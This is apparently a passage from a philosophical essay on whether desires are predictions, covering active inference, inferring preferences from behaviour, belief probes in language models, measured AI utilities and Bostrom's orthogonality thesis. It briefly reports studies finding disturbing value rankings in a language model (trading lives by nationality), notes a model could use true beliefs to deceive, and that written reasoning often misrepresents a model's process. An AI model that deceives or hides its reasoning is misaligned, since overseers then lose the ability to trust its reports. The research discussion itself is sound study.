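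One can block this option by making the prediction too precise for any evidence to change. But Klein argued in a later paper that this makes it impossible to learn what is worth doing. Junker and colleagues describe his example of someone whose actions follow from the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If the prediction can't change, she will keep drinking the water after she learns it is contaminated. If ordinary evidence can change it, a long period of being thirsty without drinking will count against it, and she may stop expecting to drink when she most needs to.

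A supporter could add an exception for contaminated water, but would then need others for seawater, for water that belongs to someone else, and so on. Klein thought it implausible that creatures start out with so many built-in exceptions. On the standard model, the person just stops wanting that water and keeps her other beliefs.

This argument works against a theory that has only one kind of prediction and one way to revise it. But the standard model has less of an advantage than Klein suggests. A defender of that model might say that the person still wants to drink safely and has learned that this water isn't safe, so a belief has changed rather than a basic desire. Still, the standard model easily explains why her thirst is not evidence that she won't drink.

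### Planning by expected free energy

In 2015, Karl Friston and other researchers introduced a version of active inference in which the agent compares possible courses of action. They call these courses policies, and they score each one by its *expected free energy*. Lower scores are better:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

*Risk* measures how far the agent's predicted outcomes differ from its *prior preference*, a probability distribution that gives high probabilities to the outcomes it seeks. *Ambiguity* measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be, on average, even if it knew the true state of its surroundings. A faulty thermometer produces ambiguity because its reading can vary while the temperature stays the same.

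To calculate the risk, one takes each possible outcome, multiplies its predicted probability by the natural logarithm of (predicted probability ÷ preferred probability), and adds up the results. The unit is the nat. Suppose an animal's prior preference is 0.9 for being warm and 0.1 for being cold. It can stay where it is, with a 0.2 chance of warmth, or move, with a 0.8 chance:

| Policy | Calculation | Risk in nats |
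|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) | 1.36 |
| Move | 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) | 0.04 |

If neither policy involves any ambiguity, moving has the lower score, so the animal is more likely to move. In Friston and colleagues' formula, the scores set the probability of each policy, and the probability of moving here is about 79 per cent. Multiplying the scores by a larger factor raises that probability.

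The animal could be certain of a cold night and still have the same prior preference of 0.9, so this preference is not an ordinary prediction about the night ahead.

### Matching a preference or maximising it

The formula has an odd consequence if the animal has a third option, a burrow that is certain to be warm. The risk of choosing the burrow is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, which is higher than the 0.04 for moving. The animal would therefore rather have an 80 per cent chance of warmth than certain warmth, even though it prefers warmth to cold.

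This happens because risk is lowest when the predicted outcomes match the preferred distribution, which includes a 10 per cent chance of cold. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) contrasts this with methods that choose actions likely to lead to highly preferred outcomes. One such method treats the logarithm of each preferred probability as a reward and chooses the policy with the highest average reward. The burrow then scores −0.11, moving −0.54 and staying −1.86, so the animal chooses the burrow.

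Ambiguity can also change the choice. So far, the animal has been unsure only whether the new place is warm or cold, and it will find out when it gets there. Suppose instead that it knows exactly what the place is like, but that anyone there feels warm 80 per cent of the time and cold the rest. The chance of feeling warm is the same, but moving now has an ambiguity of 0.50 and a total score of 0.54, so the burrow becomes the better choice. Gottwald and Braun point out that an agent's preference between two actions can reverse in this way even when the probabilities of what it will observe stay the same.

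A supporter can explain the difference as curiosity. In the first case, the animal learns something about the place by going there, and expected free energy assigns value to information. This is often an advantage, because even an agent with no preferred outcomes will explore, choosing whichever policy reduces its uncertainty most. But the animal has no obvious reason to risk a cold night just to find out whether it will be cold. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, suggest counting information only when it concerns things the agent has preferences about. That would prevent some pointless exploration, but not in this example, because the animal has a preference about warmth.

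### Whether planning agents have desires

Clark meant his single kind of state to replace desire, and Friston has at times agreed with him. In 2020, Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark wrote that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". That year, Yon and colleagues suggested that the planning version could restore the distinction between belief and desire, since it has separate predictions about the world and about actions. They added that its theorists had not taken this step. They thought the distinction was also needed in psychiatry. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect, which is hard to explain if an urge is just a prediction.

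Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer took the step in 2022. They argued that some terms in the formula for expected free energy play the role of desires, while others play that of beliefs. Junker and colleagues develop a similar view by looking at how programmers usually build these agents. The program stores three main sets of numbers:

- Matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world.
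- Matrix B gives the probability that an action will change one state into another.
- Matrix C contains the preferred outcomes.

Junker and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it updates A and learns to expect blue everywhere. Its preference for red, encoded in C, does not change, so what it wants differs from what it believes. They conclude that the planning version is compatible with the Humean theory, although the earlier version with optimistic priors is not.

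The main objection is that C contains only more beliefs. A standard textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston describes a preference for a course of action as "simply a belief about what it expects to do". Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution, whatever the agent uses it for. Whether a distribution is a belief in the ordinary sense depends on what it does, and C sets the standard for choosing between policies but does not track how the world is.

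This is a good answer. The two distributions can be different kinds of state even though both are called "beliefs", just as a price and a temperature are different kinds of quantity even when both are stored as numbers. The answer also means that the planning version supports something close to the standard model, because a preference in C moves the agent but does not represent anything as a fact. It is not an estimate of how good red is, so it can't be mistaken in the way that Railton thinks a desire can.

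The 2026 paper by Wilson and colleagues, which has Friston among its authors, goes further. It claims that active inference "explicitly preserves" the structure of belief and desire, and proposes to use this structure to judge whether artificial systems are agents. To illustrate the proposal, the paper describes an agent in a T-shaped maze:

1. Cheese is at the end of one arm and a shock at the end of the other. The agent prefers cheese but does not know which side it is on.
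2. The agent can enter an arm, where it will be trapped, or first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is.
3. Wilson and colleagues measure how many distinguishable results it can bring about, a quantity called *empowerment*. This is 1 bit at the start, about 1.58 bits after the agent visits the cue, and 0 in either arm.

The maze shows that finding things out can increase an agent's control over what happens to it. It is weak evidence about belief and desire, because Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand and gave it a preference for cheese. The claim that the numbers they set *are* beliefs and desires rests on the kind of argument Junker and colleagues give, rather than on the agent's behavior.

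Wilson and colleagues also hold that an agent is always rational given its model. They attribute odd behaviour to false beliefs or unusual preferences, never to the way the agent decides. This leaves no place for one of the failures that interest Railton, in which a person's motivation stops following her evaluation. A modeller could describe someone who craves a drug she no longer values as having an unusual preference for it, but would then need to add something to the model to represent what she values.

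### How much of this is reward under another name

Wilson and colleagues stress that preferences in active inference are not rewards but the logarithms of prior probabilities. *Hierarchical Active Inference* equates the incentive value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability. In the animal example, prior probabilities of 0.9 for warmth and 0.1 for cold correspond to a reward for warmth that is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the reward for cold. A difference in notation alone cannot show that the agent has no rewards.

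Gottwald and Braun show that in one version of active inference, from 2018, the difference is only notational. This version multiplies the desired distribution directly into the agent's model of the world. That makes it a special case of *control as inference*, a method that starts from rewards and that machine learning researchers already used.

They also make several technical criticisms that affect the claim to have unified belief and desire:

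- *The preferences are an input.* The desired distribution is given and fixed. The theory explains how an agent pursues it, not where it comes from.
- *There is no unique way to combine preferences with the world model.* Researchers have proposed several methods, none of which follows from first principles. In simple simulations of an agent moving around a grid, they lead to very different behaviour.
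- *The most popular version does not minimise a single free energy.* Ordinary Bayesian inference fits the agent's estimates to a fixed target. Here, the target itself depends on the estimates and shifts as they change. In practice, researchers let perception and action minimise two different quantities.

The last criticism matters most for the dispute about desire, because the main reason for thinking that desires might be dispensable was the promise of explaining perception and action as one process. Some supporters seem to accept that there are two quantities involved. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes two "complementary objective functions", one that measures how well the agent's model fits past observations and another that scores future actions against its preferences. This is a reasonable way to design an agent, but it looks much like giving the agent separate beliefs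 and desires.

Gottwald and Braun's criticisms show that the mathematics of active inference gives no independent reason to think that desire is a kind of prediction, though active inference could still be right about the brain. The criticisms apply to particular versions of active inference, and later versions may avoid some of them.

### Why an unmet preference survives

On Railton's account, the lawyer still wants partnership after the firm passes her over, because she has learned nothing new about what partnership is like.

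The agent that prefers red also keeps its preference when it sees only blue, but for a different reason. Researchers have written rules for updating A and B, but most models have no rule for updating C, so the program has no way to change the preference. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* makes a similar assumption about living things, saying that preferences linked to survival, such as being full instead of starving, are "likely to be hardwired". This is plausible for hunger, since an animal that stopped wanting food whenever food was scarce would leave few descendants. But that explanation comes from evolution rather than from the model, and it doesn't cover a desire to be a partner in a law firm.

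Noor Sajid and colleagues (2021) let an agent learn its preferences. After exploring its surroundings, the agent came to prefer whatever it observed most often. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent ordering at random in the only restaurant in an Italian village. By chance it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to prefer spaghetti, orders it more, and ends up eating nothing else, regardless of how the food tastes. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles, which they acknowledge is counterintuitive.

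This rule is almost the opposite of Railton's. Under it, a preference that is never met fades because the outcome is rare, while a disappointing outcome becomes more attractive the more often it occurs. The lawyer would come to like dull work by doing a lot of it. To get Railton's result, the rule would have to respond to a signal of how good an outcome was when it occurred, not just how often it occurred, and that signal would play much the same role as a reward. One could then ask again whether the preference is the desire or only a prediction of that signal.

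Kiverstein and colleagues look to feeling for the missing signal. They start with *first priors*, expectations about the bodily conditions a person must maintain to stay alive, such as a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5°C. Because this temperature is normally so stable, the brain treats any departure from it as highly reliable information and prioritizes correcting it. They then extend the idea to habits and skills, so a person's brain can also expect a morning coffee and act to bring it about.

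Regularity alone can't explain desire, since a prisoner's days are extremely predictable and he may still want to be somewhere else. Kiverstein and colleagues can give a better answer, because they also think that feelings reflect whether something is good or bad for the person and adjust the precision of predictions about action. The prisoner feels bad in his cell, so predictions of being elsewhere could come to motivate him. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, likewise defines desire as an inference that begins with the agent's feelings and ends with the precision of its policies, and concludes that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary.

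In both proposals, an evaluation regulates what guides action, and Railton thinks desire has this same structure. Both are therefore closer to his view than Clark's account, which has a single kind of state, or the planning version, which has fixed preferences. Whether they eliminate desire depends on whether we call the evaluation a desire. If a feeling that something is bad moves a person to change it, a Humean will say that the feeling is, or includes, a desire.

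### What a successful model proves

In 2022, researchers reported that neurons growing in a dish had learned to hit the ball with the paddle in the video game Pong. Whenever the paddle missed, the researchers sent the neurons unpredictable noise. Friston and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in a simulation based on active inference. They argue that reinforcement learning can't explain it, because nobody knows what a culture of neurons finds rewarding.

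That is a reason nobody could have chosen a reward in advance, but it does not rule out explaining the behaviour by reward. A rival theorist could count the noise as a negative reward and try to build a reinforcement learner that plays equally well. If she succeeded, both programs would fit the behaviour, though only one would contain a reward function. Gottwald and Braun similarly point out that designers can specify a utility function when they build a system, but someone who only observes a system often cannot tell what its utility function is, or whether it has one.

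Some supporters of active inference appeal to the more general *free energy principle*, the claim that anything that maintains itself over time will appear to model and predict its surroundings. Yon and colleagues note that this applies to bacteria and birch trees as well as brains. If it applies to birch trees, then the fact that it applies to a creature cannot show that the creature has beliefs or that it lacks desires. Junker and colleagues add that the principle may mean only that such systems behave *as if* they minimised free energy. On that reading, it is compatible with any mechanism that produces the right behaviour, including one with desires separate from beliefs.

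A working model does prove that an arrangement is *possible*, and therefore coherent. The agent that prefers red shows that a system can keep a goal while learning that its surroundings never satisfy it. An actor-critic learner shows that an evaluation can regulate action and improve with experience.

To show that people or animals have the same arrangement, researchers need to change one part and see whether the others stay the same. Robinson and Berridge did something like this with the rats that suddenly needed salt. The rats' attraction to the salt lever changed overnight. A Q-learner's table could not have changed in this way, because no new outcome had occurred, and a planning agent with a fixed matrix C would have kept avoiding the lever. Either could reproduce the result if a programmer made reward or preference depend on the state of the body, as the model with the factor κ does.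 But the programmer would be adding that dependence to fit what the rats did, not because the theory had predicted it.

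## Attributing beliefs and desires to artificial agents

The programmer of an active inference agent decides which numbers will serve as its preferences. Nobody makes that decision for a system trained as one large neural network, so an observer has to interpret either its behaviour or unlabelled numbers to say what it believes or wants.

### One action, many explanations

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction in a corridor and turns left. At least three pairs of belief and desire would explain the turn:

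- It wants to reach the charging station and believes that the station is on the left.
- It wants to avoid the charging station and believes that the station is on the right.
- It wants to deliver a parcel and believes that the right office is on the left.

An observer could test these explanations by moving the charging station in full view of the robot, much as animal researchers spoil a food. But the test works only if the robot acts sensibly given its beliefs and desires. The theorem that choices among conditional options determine a person's beliefs and desires likewise assumes that the person is rational.

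Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They suppose the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it longer would add nothing. They divide the explanation of the agent's behaviour into a reward function, which here scores each available action, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything about how the agent reasons, including its biases.

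If the robot turns left at every junction, these three pairs all fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Turns left whatever the rewards are | 0 for either turn |
| Takes the turn with the highest immediate reward | 1 for left, 0 for right |
| Takes the turn with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for left, 0 for right |

In fact, any reward function at all fits the robot's behaviour if the planner ignores it.

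It is natural to reply that we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and argue that this does not help:

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the agent's behaviour. A pair that fits the behaviour therefore can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself.
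2. A short program can construct each pair in the table from that description, so none of them is much more complex than it.
3. The pairs in the table are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

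The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the explanation people would find sensible is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that this explanation is more complex than the ones in the table. Their reason is that it would have to specify a lot, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity doesn't rule out an agent that wants the opposite of what it seems to want.

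They compare their result to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. The comparison is loose, because what an agent wants is a fact about the agent. The missing premise is an assumption about how the agent's wants lead to action. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Researchers who infer preferences from choices have to make such an assumption too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the preferences of language models from economic choice tasks. It assumes that the more a model values an option, the more likely it is to choose it, except in occasional lapses when it chooses at random. This assumption is sensible, but the choices don't establish it. Under the same assumption, an agent that reliably chose what it liked least would appear to have the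 opposite preferences.

### Finding a belief inside a language model

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about observers who see only behaviour, but researchers can also examine the internal workings of an artificial system. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. Its developers first train it to predict existing text and then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly.

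Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that behaviour is poor evidence of what such a model believes. We can find out how confident a person is by offering her bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can read every number in the network, change any of them, and restart the model in exactly the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal pattern that marks sentences as true or false, and propose four conditions for calling it belief-like:

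- *Accuracy*: the pattern marks sentences correctly on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the markings are logically consistent and do not change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- *Uniformity*: the same pattern works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the pattern to decide what to write.

All four are matters of degree. Uniformity is partly for the researchers' benefit, since a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that they could not decode.

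Herrmann and Levinstein motivate their conditions with failures of earlier methods. Researchers usually look for such a pattern with a *probe*, a small program trained to read some property off the network's internal activity. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones very accurately, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something other than truth that coincided with it in the original sentences. Another group had looked only for coherence, but a network could also coherently represent things other than its own beliefs, such as what most Westerners believe.

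To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to stay dry on a rainy day. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its internal activity so that the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the change is evidence that it was using a belief about umbrellas.

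This test changes a belief while holding the goal fixed, which is seldom possible using behaviour alone. However, the goal of staying dry comes from the question. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that true beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform, so even a researcher with full access to the network can't predict how a belief will affect the model's answers without also knowing what the model desires.

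### Why goals are harder to find

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to identify all of an artificial system's important propositional attitudes. He imagines a "thought log" that lists them as they occur. A simple log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

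Attributing beliefs and desires to a system requires knowing more than which concepts are active in it. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, or might have one as its goal. Some current methods find patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. One such pattern in a language model responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge. This suggests that the pattern represents the bridge, but it doesn't show whether the model believes or wants anything about it.

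Probes work better for beliefs than for goals because training a probe requires examples with known answers. Researchers can label a sentence true or false by checking the facts, but to train a probe for goals, they would need examples in which they already knew what the system wanted. Chalmers also considers asking models to write out their reasoning, which may mention goals, but he notes that what they write often misrepresents the process that produced the answer.

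Chalmers bases his account of goals on what is essentially Stalnaker's definition of desire, and suspects that something like it is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. He also proposes broader notions that do not require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent a room as being at 60 degrees and aim at 70. These notions help predict what a machine will do. But a thermostat has no favourable view of 70 degrees, just as Quinn's man has none of switching on radios, so finding goals in this broad sense would not show that a system had desires as Railton defines them.

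Wilson and colleagues hold that a system is an agent only if an observer can trace its actions back to the internal states that caused them. Their active inference agents meet this condition easily because the programmer has labelled the relevant numbers. The condition is questionable for agents in general, since people acted on their desires long before anyone could trace an action through a brain.

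Patrick Butlin approaches goals through a system's training. In "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" (2022), he contrasts *supervised learning*, in which a program learns to match each input with a correct output, with reinforcement learning. A supervised learner improves its response to one input at a time, while a reinforcement learner can also discover that an action is worth taking because of the situation it leads to, as when a chess program gives up a piece to win later. Butlin argues that this difference makes reinforcement learners, but not supervised learners, agents. "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024) adds that a learner can act for reasons if it uses a model of its surroundings to search through the consequences of its actions.

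On Butlin's view, a goal can belong to the learner even though a programmer chose the reward, because training has shaped the learner's actions to achieve certain effects. Evolution likewise shaped what people find rewarding, yet we still regard their hunger for food as their own. His test is harder to apply to language models, since their developers first train them to predict text, which is supervised learning, and then use reinforcement learning. The test also doesn't identify exactly which goal a system has acquired. A robot rewarded for reaching a green door at the end of a corridor may have learned to seek green things, doors or the ends of corridors.

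### Measuring preferences by forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to discover language models' preferences by asking them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

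To turn the answers into a scale, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time.

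The larger models gave more consistent answers. A set of preferences is cyclic if it ranks *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*. Choosing at random in each comparison would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Probes could also predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. In another test with open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

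Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-4o's choices and calculated that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. However, decision theory requires only that preferences be consistent. A model's ranking could be consistent without reflecting what the model wants, just as a well-informed person could rank 500 wines by price without wanting any of them.

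### How far the answers depend on the question

A preference should not depend on how someone asks about it. Mazeika and colleagues put their questions to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, and also varied the wording, added typos and changed the labels for the options. The resulting rankings correlated strongly across these variations.

Answers were less stable in other tests. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave language models questions from surveys of cultural values. Their answers changed significantly when the response scale ran in the opposite direction or when they had to reply with only the label of an option, although the meaning of the question was the same. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave four models moral dilemmas worded in several ways. It asked them "Should I pull the lever?" in one version and whether pulling it is morally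 permissible in another. The first question is a request for advice, which a model may refuse to give for reasons unrelated to its view of the dilemma. The paper concludes that no wording gives privileged access to a model's underlying disposition.

These findings are compatible with Mazeika's, because a ranking of hundreds of outcomes can remain much the same overall while many of the close comparisons change. Forced choices also mislead most in close comparisons. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depends on the circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. Many of the preferences in a forced-choice ranking may therefore exist only because the model had to pick an option. Answering "it depends" doesn't mean that a model is indifferent,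 though, since a person with strong values might say the same about a vaguely described dilemma.

Mazeika and colleagues noticed a related effect in their data. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders made their scale fit better. The better fit is weak evidence for that interpretation, since averaging would also remove a meaningless habit of choosing a particular letter.

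### Whether the preferences motivate anything

In humans, a desire affects more than answers to questions about it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes that they say they prefer:

1. They measured seven models' preferences among religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted scales predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that had not been used to fit them.
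2. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome.
3. For each task, they compared work done for an outcome the model had ranked high with work done for one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models judged which was better without knowing which was which.

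Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties, a rate indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since urging them to try hard produced the better version 76.8 per cent of the time. The promised outcomes did have some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' work beat work done with no sponsor in only 40.5 per cent of comparisons.

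On the motivational conception of desire, this is evidence that the rankings do not measure desires. On Railton's account, it might be a case of evaluation without the corresponding motivation, as in weakness of will. But that description assumes that evaluation and motivation normally go together in these models. If they do not, a ranking that fails to motivate is not an instance of weakness of will.

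The identification problem also limits the result. A person who wanted the outcome would not try harder if she thought the sponsor was imaginary or that extra effort would not help her win. Zhou and Ackerman did not measure whether the models believed either of these things. The models' poorer work for harmful causes might suggest that they took the promises seriously, but it could also be a trained reaction to harmful text. Effort is also only one sign of desire, and Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused.

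### Whether a trained model learns from disappointment

Railton's definition suggests another test. If a language model has desires in his sense, it should tend to favour an outcome less when that outcome turns out worse than the model expected.

After training, nothing in the network itself can change in this way. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that in the models most people use, the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, are frozen or nearly so. A standard model therefore keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If a task goes badly on Monday, a new conversation on Tuesday starts with the same weights.

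Training changes a model's preferences, though not necessarily through disappointment. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The training moved the model's answers towards the target answers without exposing it to any of the outcomes. Reinforcement learning is closer to Railton's account, but, as with simpler learners, it is unclear whether the corrected prediction is a desire or a belief.

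A model can respond to new information within a conversation without any change in its weights. Suppose a programming assistant recommends a software package, finds that it keeps crashing, and recommends another. Its tendency to recommend the first package has weakened because the results were worse than it had predicted. The change disappears when the conversation ends, but this is not a good reason to disregard it. A man with severe amnesia who dislikes a dish and pushes it away has surely stopped wanting it, even if he will order it again tomorrow. Railton's definition does not require a correction to last for any particular length of time. A system that writes notes and rereads them could also carry the change into its next conversation.

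However, the assistant may only have learned a fact. It wanted to write a program that works, and it now has evidence that this package won't help. A defender of the standard model says the same about the disappointed lawyer. To look for a change that belief does not explain, researchers could ask an AI model to choose between kinds of task and predict how each would go. They could then let it do a task that turns out badly and ask again. If its choices changed while its predictions stayed the same, or kept changing after its predictions had settled, something besides the predictions would be responsible.

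Another question is whether the model has to do the task itself or only read about the result. A rat has to taste the food, and two dull months may affect the young lawyer more than being told that partnership is dull. A model that takes in only text also receives the result of its own work as text, so it is unclear what experience could add to a description.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the measured utilities change within long conversations by asking their questions after increasing amounts of software-engineering text. They hardly changed, which shows that text unrelated to the outcomes does not disturb the preferences. But the models could not have learned from such text that an outcome was worse than expected.

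### Bostrom's thesis and its debt to Hume

Whether an artificial agent's desires respond to what it learns matters for the *orthogonality thesis*, which Nick Bostrom defended in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). On this thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends.

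One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is worth doing and that this discovery would move it to act. Bostrom notes that the Humean theory of motivation would answer this objection, since it holds that no belief moves an agent without a desire. But he says that his thesis does not depend on the theory, and describes three ways in which it could be true even if Hume was wrong:

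- Beliefs might be able to motivate, but a strong enough desire to count sand could always outweigh them.
- Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but an agent could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.
- An intelligent system might be so unlike a human being that nothing in it corresponds to belief or desire.

The support from Hume depends on which version of the Humean theory is true. If Smith's version is true, the machine could reason from a belief that something is valuable to a desire for it. Sinhababu's version rules this out, but it is a claim about human beings and may not be true of machines.

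Bostrom can better defend his thesis by appealing to his narrow definition of intelligence. Smith could say that a machine that recognises what is valuable and still wants only to count sand is irrational. Bostrom can agree, because his thesis concerns skill at prediction and planning, which a machine could have without being fully rational in Smith's sense.

### What Railton's view would change

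Railton's account seems to threaten the thesis more directly. If desires include expectations that experience can correct, a more intelligent agent should be better at correcting them. It might then grow tired of counting sand, as the lawyer grew tired of partnership.

Whether a machine that counts grains would stop wanting to count them depends on what it finds satisfying. If each grain counted gives it exactly the satisfaction it expected, it will never be disappointed, however intelligent it becomes. An equally intelligent machine might find counting dull and stop. Learning brings an agent's desires into line with whatever the agent uses to evaluate outcomes, and different machines could evaluate outcomes differently. To show that intelligence itself favours some goals over others, Railton would need an independent standard of value, which his 2017 account lacks, and every capable learner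 would have to come to recognise that standard.

A programmer could also build a machine that pursues a fixed goal, such as counting sand, and never evaluates the results. Railton might deny that it *desires* to count sand, because it has no attitude that experience could correct. The machine would still count sand, so denying that it has a desire would change how we describe it without affecting Bostrom's claim that it is possible.

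In "Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial" (2020), Railton argues that artificial systems that act with some independence need to be able to detect and respond to the ethically relevant features of a situation, and he looks to human learning for an idea of how they might acquire this ability. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a machine that *could* learn to care about people's interests could also be built or trained so that it never does. Railton's view conflicts only with the stronger assumption that an intelligent agent's final goals will stay fixed whatever it experiences. If he is right, a machine's eventual desires may depend as much on the feedback it gets as on its initial goal. A machine that learns how its actions affect people, and evaluates outcomes partly by those effects, could come to want different things from one that only receives a count of grains.
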